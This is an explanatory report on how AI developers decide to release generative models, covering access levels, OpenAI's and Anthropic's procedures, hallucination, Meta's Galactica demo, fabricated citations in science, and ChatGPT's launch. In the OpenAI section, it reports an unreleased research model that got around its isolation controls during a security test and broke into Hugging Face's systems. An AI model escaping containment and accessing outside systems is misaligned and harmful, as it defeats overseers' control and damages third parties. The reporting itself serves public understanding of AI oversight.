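# Opening Generative AI Models to the Public: Reliability Warnings, Pressure to Release and Responsibility for Misuse

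## How the decision to open a model to the public is made

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or code on request. Language models, which produce text, run chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies that train these models decide whether, when and on what conditions outsiders may use them. When they decide, they usually know that the model will sometimes state falsehoods and that some people will misuse it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) found no standard for responsible release and no body able to set one. California and the European Union have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish their safety procedures, but the decision to release still rests mainly with the developer.

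Many people first use a new model through a public demo, which the developer presents as a trial and anyone can try on a website or in an app. A product, by contrast, is offered for regular use, often for money, and customers can reasonably expect it to work. "Research preview" is a looser term for a model that the developer considers unfinished and wants feedback on, and it may be open to everyone or only to a few invited testers. ChatGPT was both a research preview and a public demo when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and it later became a product on the same web page. A demo can also end quickly, as when Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days.

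Meta could withdraw the demo because it ran on Meta's own computers. When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone with enough computing power can then download them and run the model privately, and the developer cannot withdraw or change those copies later.

### Levels of access and what a developer can take back

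Solaiman distinguishes six levels of access, from keeping a model secret to releasing all of it. The examples below date from 2018 to 2022 and show how each developer first released its system. The last column follows from how each form of access works.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher | Everything but the announcement |
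| Gradual or staged | Access for small groups, or to smaller versions, first | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Any stage not yet begun; earlier stages only if the model stayed on the developer's computers |
| Hosted | A website or app for typing requests and reading output | ChatGPT, Midjourney | The model, its filters and any user's access, but not output that users have already copied or acted on |
| Cloud-based or API (a connection for other programs) | The ability to build the model into other software, sometimes to adapt it | OpenAI's GPT-3 | The same as for hosted access, though withdrawal also breaks what others have built |
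| Downloadable | The parameters | Meta's OPT-175B | Only future downloads from the developer's own site |
| Fully open | Parameters, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J | Only future downloads; outsiders can also rebuild the model from its parts |

The biggest step is from API access to a downloadable model. With API access and the levels above it in the table, the developer can watch for suspicious activity, limit how many requests a user sends, quickly add a filter or switch the model off. Once the model can be downloaded, users can remove the filters, and the developer cannot reliably detect this.

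At most of these levels, developers can also restrict who gets access, for instance by vetting applicants. Solaiman considers this worthwhile but imperfect, because approved users share passwords and screens, and those who hold the parameters can pass them on too. A leak can also disrupt a plan to release a model gradually. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the parameters later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

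Closed release also has risks. Outside researchers can audit a downloadable model far more thoroughly than one they can only query, and closed release leaves a few rich companies with most of the control over how the technology develops. But a developer who is unsure how a model will behave in public has a clear reason to start with hosted access, because it can still release the weights later, and that release can't be undone.

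### From trained model to launch at OpenAI

Outsiders can use OpenAI's documents to follow a model from training to launch in some detail. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. When OpenAI (2026) announced this document, it still called its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, the foundation of its approach.

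OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). To reach the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, the measures that limit harmful output or use. During research, staff train and test the model in an environment with no internet connection. During internal deployment, employees use it for their ordinary work, for example in an in-house ChatGPT, and their observations inform the decision on whether to release it to the public. Internal deployment has its own dangers because the model can now reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

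Before a public release, OpenAI tests a model's capabilities. The tests measure danger indirectly, since testers can't let people make a weapon to find out whether the model helps them. OpenAI has defined three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over the model. A model enters the second biological tier, for example, if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. A low score can help rule the tier out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model belongs there, so the company looks for further evidence from expert testers and outside evaluators. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw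 out its abilities. OpenAI has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

The expert testers try to provoke failures before the public does, a practice the industry calls red-teaming. OpenAI described its red-teaming of GPT-4o, launched in 2024, in a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. More than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, worked on successive versions over several months. OpenAI promises less in its 2026 policy, under which it "may" seek outside input. 日本時事新聞 reports that in practice OpenAI has third parties test its most capable models and uses its own automated attack system to probe the safeguards again before launch.

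OpenAI then assesses what risk remains with the safeguards in place. These include classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests, as well as monitoring and investigating suspicious accounts after launch. If the remaining risk is above what OpenAI considers acceptable, it does not release the model until it has added enough protection. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. At launch, the company publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

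A dangerous ability does not by itself keep a model from the public. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated "High", and for a model rated "Critical" it also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, describes the first model the company had rated Critical. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company responded with stronger safeguards for the release.

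The people who advise on, make and oversee OpenAI's release decisions all work for the company or sit on its board. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from several departments, gives advice. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, and "OpenAI Leadership" then decides, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* defines that phrase as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. A board committee oversees these decisions. It can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, according to a February 2025 update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

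The procedure depends on OpenAI judging its models correctly, and in 2026 it misjudged one badly. In July, an unreleased research model got around the controls meant to isolate it during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, but two weeks later it still used the existing thresholds to rate Astra. The framework's staffing is also in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness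 team*.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the decision to release a Claude model is made jointly by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They base it on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each model, though a significantly more capable model requires its own analysis. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in appointing the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it, however, if the case for going ahead leans heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. Anthropic commits to explaining whether the benefits justify the risk, whereas OpenAI asks whether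 the remaining risk is low enough.

Either way, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no test can determine. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) calls this arguably the hardest step in releasing a general-purpose model, because it mixes technical and moral judgment. Engineers in older fields can often look up a limit that legislators have approved, but AI developers have no such limits to consult. Under the paper's interpretation of the EU's AI Act, the moral judgment should not be left to a company's engineers or managers alone, and should draw on what society as a whole finds acceptable. Neither company's procedure includes a step for taking society's view into account.

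The most formal part of the release procedure also sets no limit on how often a model may be wrong before the public can use it, and this second gap may matter more for a public demo. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Anthropic likewise limits its policy to catastrophic risks. A chatbot that invents a court case or a crime in someone's biography falls far below these thresholds.

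### Why language models state falsehoods

Hallucination is the industry's word for fluent output that is false or has no basis in any source. It originates in how developers build language models. In the first and longest phase of training, a model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of one), given everything before it. To write an answer, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats, without checking at any step whether the text is true.

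This works surprisingly well for much of what people ask, because true statements about common subjects recur in the training text, while false ones vary. The capital of France comes up thousands of times, but an obscure chemist's birthday may come up once or never. The model has still learned the form of a sentence about a birthday, so it spreads its probability over many plausible dates and produces one of them in the same assured tone it would use for Paris.

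Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into a statistical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They showed that for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after the first phase of training should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Mistakes in the training text and questions with false premises add further errors. Letting the model search the web helps with many of these errors, though the model can still misread what it finds.

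Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of answering "I don't know" in large part because of the tests developers use to measure progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so developers who train for high scores will tend to end up with models that guess. They propose a penalty for wrong answers. If the test designer wants an answer only when the model's chance of being right is above some level *t*, each error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 75%, the penalty is three points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds 75%. Below that, declining to answer scores better on average.

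The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this tendency to guess with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm's "hallucination rate" is based only on the questions that a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined.

This rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not the share of its answers that are false. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. The first answers 80 correctly, guesses wrongly on 12 and declines 8, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The second answers 40 correctly, also guesses wrongly on 12 and declines 48, so its rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%. Although the second model's rate is a third as high, a user who receives an answer from it is more likely to have received a false one (12 of 52, against 12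 of 92). Anyone deciding whether a model is fit for the public needs its accuracy as well as this rate, preferably both measured on the sort of questions the public will ask.

### Wrong output, careless reliance and misuse

People debating release often confuse three problems that need different remedies. Suppose a chatbot gives a lawyer a precedent that does not exist. The first problem is wrong output, a fault in the model that the developer can reduce with better training or access to a legal database. If the lawyer puts the precedent into a court filing without looking it up, the second problem is overreliance, which means acting on a model's output when it is wrong. This second cause of harm can be addressed separately, by making the lawyer more careful or the answer easier to check.

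Suppose that somebody asks the same chatbot for a convincing fake judgment to use against a neighbour. This is deliberate misuse. The model has made no mistake from the user's point of view, and a more capable model would produce a better forgery. Safeguards such as refusals, filters and account bans help here. The same applies to the cyberattacks and weapons in the companies' frameworks, where a correct answer is more dangerous than a wrong one. Making a model much more reliable could therefore weaken the case for releasing it.

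These problems can overlap. Misuse can be careless as well as malicious, and a clinic that lets a general chatbot set drug doses against the developer's rules is both misusing the model and relying on it too much. But identifying which problem is at issue usually shows what a proposed remedy can do. A notice that the chatbot makes mistakes may lead the lawyer to check the precedent, but it does not reduce the number of precedents the chatbot invents or deter the forger.

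Notices come in two kinds, and developers often use both at once. With a reliability warning, the developer tells users that output may be wrong and needs checking, perhaps in a line under the text box. The warning works if people check more, or check the right things. A liability disclaimer is a contract term by which the developer tries to avoid legal responsibility for what the model produces, for example by supplying the service "as is" and capping damages. It succeeds if a court enforces it, which may happen even if the user did not read it carefully.

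The same warning can inform users and protect the developer legally. "Do not rely on this system for medical advice" is useful guidance to a patient, and the developer's lawyers may later cite it as proof that the patient knew the risk. But the two aims can also call for different warnings. Someone who wants users to check the answers would put a short, specific warning next to those most likely to be wrong, while someone who mainly wants legal protection has reason to write a broad one that applies to everything. Both kinds of warning address the user. Third parties, such as the neighbour in the forged judgment or a person about whom a chatbot has invented a crime, have seen no warning and agreed to no terms.

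## Galactica: the science model withdrawn after three days

On 15 November 2022 Meta opened a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists. Every answer carried a warning that it might be unreliable. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, its third day. Two years later, the people involved still disagreed about whether to blame the model, the publicity or the critics. Several of them had also predicted how such models would affect science, and researchers have since counted enough invented references to test some of those predictions.

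### What Meta built and what it promised

Papers with Code, a small team inside Meta's AI research division, built Galactica. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that scientists cannot keep up with their own literature, noting that one preprint server alone received 516 papers a day in May 2022. A search engine only points to documents, but a language model might combine their contents and write a review or encyclopedia article. The team therefore trained models of five sizes, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on text chosen for its quality: 48 million papers, plus code, reference works and databases of proteins and chemicals.

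The team also wanted the model to supply citations. In the training text they wrapped each reference in a pair of markers, so that a user could type a sentence, add the opening marker and have the model fill in a paper. Galactica generated the reference token by token, like the rest of its text, instead of looking it up, so it could attribute a plausible title to a real person who had not written such a paper.

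Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica's citations on 1,869 passages kept out of the training data. The largest model named the reference that the passage's author had used 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search tool tested. Many of the misses may have been real papers that the author did not cite, rather than inventions, but 36.6% is still low for anyone who wants a finished reference list. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model's answers are true, the largest model scored 26%, against 21% for Meta's general-purpose model OPT. The team called the 26% score low in absolute terms, and inferred that poor training data could not be the only reason language models do badly on the test.

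Anyone who read the Galactica paper to the end would also have learned that the model was unfinished. It favoured much-cited papers, and so it "likely requires augmentation before being used in a production environment". The paper listed a way of verifying output as future work and called it critical for production use of any language model.

Meta publicised Galactica's abilities more prominently than its unreliability. The launch tweet said that it could summarise the literature, solve maths problems and generate "Wiki articles". Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", a line that the statistician Andrew Gelman quoted in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism of the work*. AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* quotes the warning shown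 with each output: "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." The model card, a technical description that came with the download, added that there were "no guarantees of truthful output".

### What testers obtained

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked Galactica how to estimate a 3D model of a clothed person from a single image, a problem in his own field. Galactica cited a paper by Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta, but neither the paper nor its code repository existed. Another answer credited an invented paper to Thiemo Alldieck of Google.

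Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked Galactica how physicists determine the gravitational constant. According to his notes, *Experiment with GALACTICA*, the answer described a test of general relativity instead. It correctly named the physicist who had proposed that test and the one who had led it, but misstated the career of at least one of them and described an earlier experiment as cancelled when it had gone ahead. On the blog AI Weirdness, a request for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which nobody has achieved, produced a history of the laser dated 1939, before the laser existed. The psychologist Gary Marcus judged that 85% of a generated encyclopedia entry about him was wrong.

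Some of the output was good. A reader of Gelman's blog posted an unedited Galactica article that correctly describes the standard methods for word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Many machine learning papers explain word embeddings, so the model had many explanations to learn from. The problem is that the paper by Pumarola reads just as well as this article.

The demo also had a filter, but it worked inconsistently. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that it returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Other users were able to generate an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

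Meta announced that it had "paused the demo for now" and that the models remained available to researchers. LeCun wrote under Gelman's post that the team was so distraught by the reaction that it took the demo down itself, without any instruction from management or the press office. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, gave a different reason a year later, saying that Meta wanted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it", according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). Both reasons may be true. Taking down the website protected people who might have trusted Galactica out of ignorance, but it did very little to stop anyone who wanted to mass-produce fake papers, because they could still download the model.

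### The dispute over what Meta had released

LeCun defended Galactica by arguing that people had judged a demo as though it were a finished product. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he compared it to a driving assistant in a car, a convenience and not a substitute for thinking. Under Gelman's post he described it as a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests what a scientist is likely to type next. When the demo closed, he tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

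"Misusing" fairly describes only part of what happened. Some people typed in prompts such as "the benefits of antisemitism" and published the results, and LeCun likened their complaints to calling for a ban on kitchen knives because you can stab people with them. Gelman replied that LeCun had said the demo was there for people to find weaknesses, and these people had found some. But Black had asked a specialist's question about his own subject, which is what Meta built the model for, and got a made-up answer. Davis made a similar point about the encyclopedia articles, in an exchange that The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica* records. When LeCun objected that Galactica wasn't meant for quick trials of that sort, Davis answered that the home page should then not invite visitors to submit a title.

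The comparison with driving is also weak because a driver can see the road and will often notice when the car drifts, whereas a scientist sees nothing wrong with a well-formed but invented reference until they look it up, and sometimes not even then. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, described such a case to 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that chatbots hallucinate, had checked the references, but he missed an invented one that the journal's editor caught.

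This was roughly what Black feared. He wrote that in every test he ran, the output was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He expected such text to slip into real submissions, where it would be hard to detect. He predicted that Alldieck and Pumarola would be cited for papers they had never written, and that other authors would then copy those citations. He thought a notice about hallucination was not enough to prevent this. Marcus went further and called the release a potential "tipping point" in the flow of misinformation.

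Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole approach. She wrote that a language model has no access to truth, only to information about how word forms are distributed in its training data, so it was "entirely predictable" that Galactica would be fluent and wrong. She had already argued against using language models as search engines in a paper published that March. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna also discussed Galactica and its defenders in an episode of their podcast, *Stochastic Parrot Galactica* (Bender and Hanna, 2022). If she is right, a larger Galactica would have had the same defect. Her argument has less force against later systems that search for documents before they answer, since these have something to check against. Taylor and colleagues had already suggested that such retrieval would probably be needed.

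Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, took a position between the two camps in his letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. He supported the research and asked critics to be kinder to the researchers. But he saw both exciting uses and a risk of large-scale fakery, and nobody had a good method for weighing them. He would have preferred Meta to assess the model more thoroughly before releasing it. He suggested limited-access trials in which outsiders could find out whether the tool was useful while the developer worked on reducing the harm.

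Ng also thought that people had judged Meta more harshly because of its record with social media. Stability AI had released its image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism. He did not find the difference unfair, since a large company can push a new product on far more people. This complicates LeCun's complaint. If a company's size and reputation affect how many people try a demo and how much they trust it, they are relevant to whether the demo is safe to open, even if the underlying model is similar to someone else's.

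### What Meta's researchers said afterwards

Willison (2023) reproduced a November 2023 account by Ross Taylor, the paper's first author. Taylor said that eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth as many as worked on comparable models elsewhere. They were "overstretched and lost situational awareness", and they released "a base model without checks". A base model has completed only the first phase of training, before developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The demo did filter certain topics, so Taylor presumably meant that nothing checked whether the output was true or sensible.

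The team opened the demo partly to find out what scientists would ask, because real questions are useful in the later phases of training. Journalists asked about other things. Taylor called this a "free goal" that the team had given them and conceded that "we should have known better". Meta had a recent precedent in BlenderBot, a chatbot that began making offensive and untrue statements soon after Meta opened a demo of it in August 2022.

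The team had also placed four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo, assuming, in what Taylor called "good faith", that people would take the model "warts and all". He wrote that "obviously this didn't work". He seems to have meant that the disclaimers did not persuade critics to treat Galactica as an experiment. It would take an experiment to show whether they made any user more careful.

Pineau agreed that Meta had misjudged what people would expect. She told VentureBeat that Galactica was "absolutely a research project" and that its release had been low-key, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's tweet. Yet "suddenly people had a product expectation", as if they could use it to write their papers. She said it hallucinated less than other models of the time, and that Meta should have published a guide to responsible use with it. For its next model, Llama, in February 2023, Meta made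 researchers fill in a form to get access. LeCun explained that last time people "threw vitriol at our face". Even so, about a week later someone posted a link to Llama's parameters on the message board 4chan.

In August 2024 LeCun and Black argued about Galactica again on X, as Amit Raja Naik reported in *Analytics India Magazine*. LeCun told Black "YOU killed it", and Black replied that LeCun had killed it himself by promising a tool that wrote papers with relevant references. Anticipating the reply that this was only a demo, Black asked whether LeCun thought the public could tell the difference "when it comes from Meta, has a slick website, and is heavily hyped". Black approved of Meta's eventual decision to offer only the model's parameters, because people could then see Galactica as a research prototype.

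Black has the stronger argument on this point, largely because Pineau had already conceded it. Even when a developer calls something a demo, users form their expectations from what the developer tells them it will do. LeCun is right that running a trial of an unfinished model is reasonable, and that some critics accused his colleagues of bad motives without evidence. But neither point explains why Meta advertised the model's ability to cite the literature when its own researchers had said that ability still needed work.

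### Testing the predictions

LeCun said in 2024 that the critics had been wrong. Language models had been widely available since ChatGPT launched two weeks after the demo closed, he said, and the scientific publication system "was not hurt", "let alone destroyed". If anything, he said, the models had helped it.

Invented references are the best available test of this, because a cited paper either exists or does not. After his own near miss, Topaz led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. *The Lancet* published the audit in May 2026, and *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises the results. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Topaz told 林 that the sharp rise began in mid-2024, which is about when one would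 expect it, since researchers took up chatbots during 2023 and biomedical papers take roughly 100 to 200 days from submission to publication.

Invented references are increasing in other fields too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that nearly 300 contained an invented reference. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference. Researchers in this field work on language technology, so ignorance of what the models do is unlikely to explain the errors. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

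These counts are easy to get wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which reported that 17% of the references in a set of survey papers about language models were phantoms. The true figure was about 0.14%. Most of the "phantoms" came from faults in how the software extracted and classified the references. Topaz put the accuracy of the *Lancet* system at 91%, so it too will have raised some false alarms, though a steady rate of them would not produce a tenfold rise. The audit could also have missed some invented references, because it verified only those with a standard identifier, about 97 million of 126 million.

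A fabricated reference does not prove that a language model wrote it. Topaz also blames journals that do not check references and paper mills, which sell fake papers. But the errors have changed. Careless authors used to get the page number wrong or misreport what a real article said. The new references have a sensible title, a believable date and the name of a real expert, but the article does not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references across several fields, found that hallucinated references disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent. The same thing happened to Pumarola and Alldieck on a much smaller scale.

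Machine-written papers are harder to count, since no test can reliably identify who wrote a sentence. The closest available figure comes from La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores "fantasmas" de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026), which reports a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic work to people who apparently do not exist. These records are evidence of fraud or badly polluted databases, but they do not show how many real authors have let a model write their papers, or whether those papers are any worse for it.

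Black's prediction about the form of the damage has held up well. Invented references entered published papers under real researchers' names, and reviewers missed them. At the time of Topaz's audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. Invented references were about 57% more common in review articles, on which doctors' guidelines partly rest, than in other papers. LeCun is closer to the truth than Marcus about the scale of the damage. One paper in 277, or about 0.4%, is affected, and most of those contain only one or two bad references. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* had GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health, and 35 of the 176 citations were invented. If scientists were pasting such lists into their papers unread, the published rate would be far higher. But LeCun's "not hurt" is too strong, and he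 said it just as the numbers were starting to climb. His claim that the models have helped science may well be correct, but a count of bad references can't test it.

The rise may not last. In late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) ran a headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". If so, the improvement will not fully show in journals until some time in 2027, because papers take time to be published.

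Very few of these references can have come from Galactica. The demo was open for three days, the sharp rise began a year and a half later, and by then scientists had far more popular chatbots. A few may have come from downloaded copies, but an audit of published papers cannot identify them. The counts are therefore relevant to what Black and LeCun said about language models in general, but they cannot show whether Meta was right to open or close the demo. They do suggest that closing it did little to protect the literature. The Decoder had predicted this in November 2022, noting that researchers might simply turn to ordinary language models that were even less accurate. The same objection does not apply to Ng's suggestion of a limited trial, which is meant to inform the developer regardless of what rivals release. A few dozen scientists asking about their own fields would probably have found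 the invented references within hours, as the public did, and Meta could then have decided what to promise.

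## The case for releasing early and learning from use

OpenAI has long argued that limited trials like the one Ng suggested are not enough, because developers can learn some of what they need to know only when ordinary people use a model for their own purposes. Under its policy of iterative deployment, the company releases successive models early so that it and society can learn from real use before more powerful models arrive.

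### The argument and how much access it requires

The argument starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says the company tries to prevent foreseeable risks, but "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI's best evidence comes from GPT-3, the language model it opened to outside developers in 2020. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) says the company had worried mainly about political disinformation and had capped the length of the model's output to make misleading articles harder to produce. It then caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. A pilot study also found that the length cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

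OpenAI learned much of this without opening GPT-3 to everyone. It started with a private trial and kept a waiting list until shortly before it published these lessons. GPT-3 therefore shows that a developer needs outsiders to use its model, including some with bad intentions, but that a group far smaller than the whole public can be enough.

Testing with a limited group is likely to miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. If 1,000 testers have ten conversations each, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them will see it. A service that handles a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. Only wide access will reveal a failure that rare, provided somebody notices it.

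OpenAI also argues that small failures now are better than large ones later. In its statement on planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than people, it says it wants to avoid having "one shot to get it right". *How we think about safety and alignment* says OpenAI now expects AI to progress gradually, so that each model is practice for the next and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI instead jumped suddenly from toy problems to transforming the world, developers could learn little from today's models and could only practice by treating each one with exaggerated caution. OpenAI says it took that approach in 2019, when it at first withheld GPT-2.

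Releasing early to learn from use works only if weak models fail in similar ways to strong ones. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". The early failures must also be small, and the developer must be able to stop them, which is much easier with a hosted model than with open weights. Public access is not essential, because developers can learn many of the same lessons from a limited trial, where failures do even less harm.

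Public access matters more for the argument that society needs time to adapt. OpenAI wants people to experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI, and governments to regulate it, while the stakes are relatively low. In *Three Observations*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, gives this as one reason for launching products "early and often". A developer can brief legislators privately, but a trial with a few hundred testers will not lead schools to rethink homework. However, a release can also speed up the changes people must adapt to. OpenAI lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment, and says it would significantly change its plans if the downsides came to outweigh the benefits.

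The last argument for releasing early is that delay withholds benefits from everyone outside the trials who could have used a model to write code or understand a letter from the tax office. A few weeks of trials, though, cause a much smaller loss than waiting until a model stops making mistakes. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, so it evidently considers some delay worthwhile.

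OpenAI's policy lets it limit who can use a model at first. In its 2023 statement, the company promised release to a "steadily broadening group of people", and its later statement allows for restricting a dangerous model to trusted users. But ChatGPT, the policy's best-known product, went from a private trial to the whole public in a day.

### How OpenAI opened ChatGPT

OpenAI put ChatGPT on a free website on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta closed Galactica. Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release" in his announcement, which Willison reprinted on its third anniversary.

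The people who built ChatGPT thought they were repackaging familiar technology. Four of them told Heaven (2023), for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Selected users had tried earlier versions for a few months, and OpenAI's staff and outside groups had tried to make the chatbot misbehave. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said the biggest worry was factual accuracy, "because the model likes to fabricate things". The team decided that ChatGPT would be fit to release if it was more truthful and safer than other available models, including InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. "Limited evaluations" suggested that it was slightly better, so they released it.

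That standard compares one model with another but doesn't account for who will use them. The earlier models had mostly reached software developers, who knew something about the technology. Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities were much the same as theirs but that it was "more accessible and usable". A model that makes errors slightly less often can still do more harm if far more people use it and they know less about it.

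Some people inside the company had doubts. In a podcast episode that OpenAI (2025) published, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, concluded that insiders judge AI badly and need frequent "contact with reality". The public's response shows that Sutskever's test was a poor guide to whether people would want the product, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the other five answers mattered.

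In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) listed the model's limitations, beginning with "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and warned that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. It said the false answers were hard to fix because the training method had no source of truth to check against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The company asked users to report problems, especially harmful output in ordinary use, and ran a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its paid service.

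OpenAI launched ChatGPT so quietly that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had happened, *The Atlantic* reported (quoted in Willison, 2023). Some who did know bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

The board did not know either. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this under oath in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that another former director, Tasha McCauley, also testified that Altman had not told the board.

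Not telling the board about the launch is defensible, since a company need not tell its directors about every minor preview and almost nobody expected this one to be major. But the people planning the launch underestimated its audience at least tenfold. If they tell the board only about launches they expect to be important, the board can't protect the company from that kind of mistake.

### Why ChatGPT survived errors like Galactica's

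ChatGPT also stated falsehoods fluently. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an early assessment from DeepLearning.AI, concluded that it wrote with more finesse and coherence than its predecessors but shared their weaknesses. Yet people rushed to use it, and OpenAI never had to withdraw it in disgrace.

Training accounts for part of the difference. Galactica was a base model, whereas OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, for the model to imitate. They then ranked several possible answers to the same message, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scored higher.

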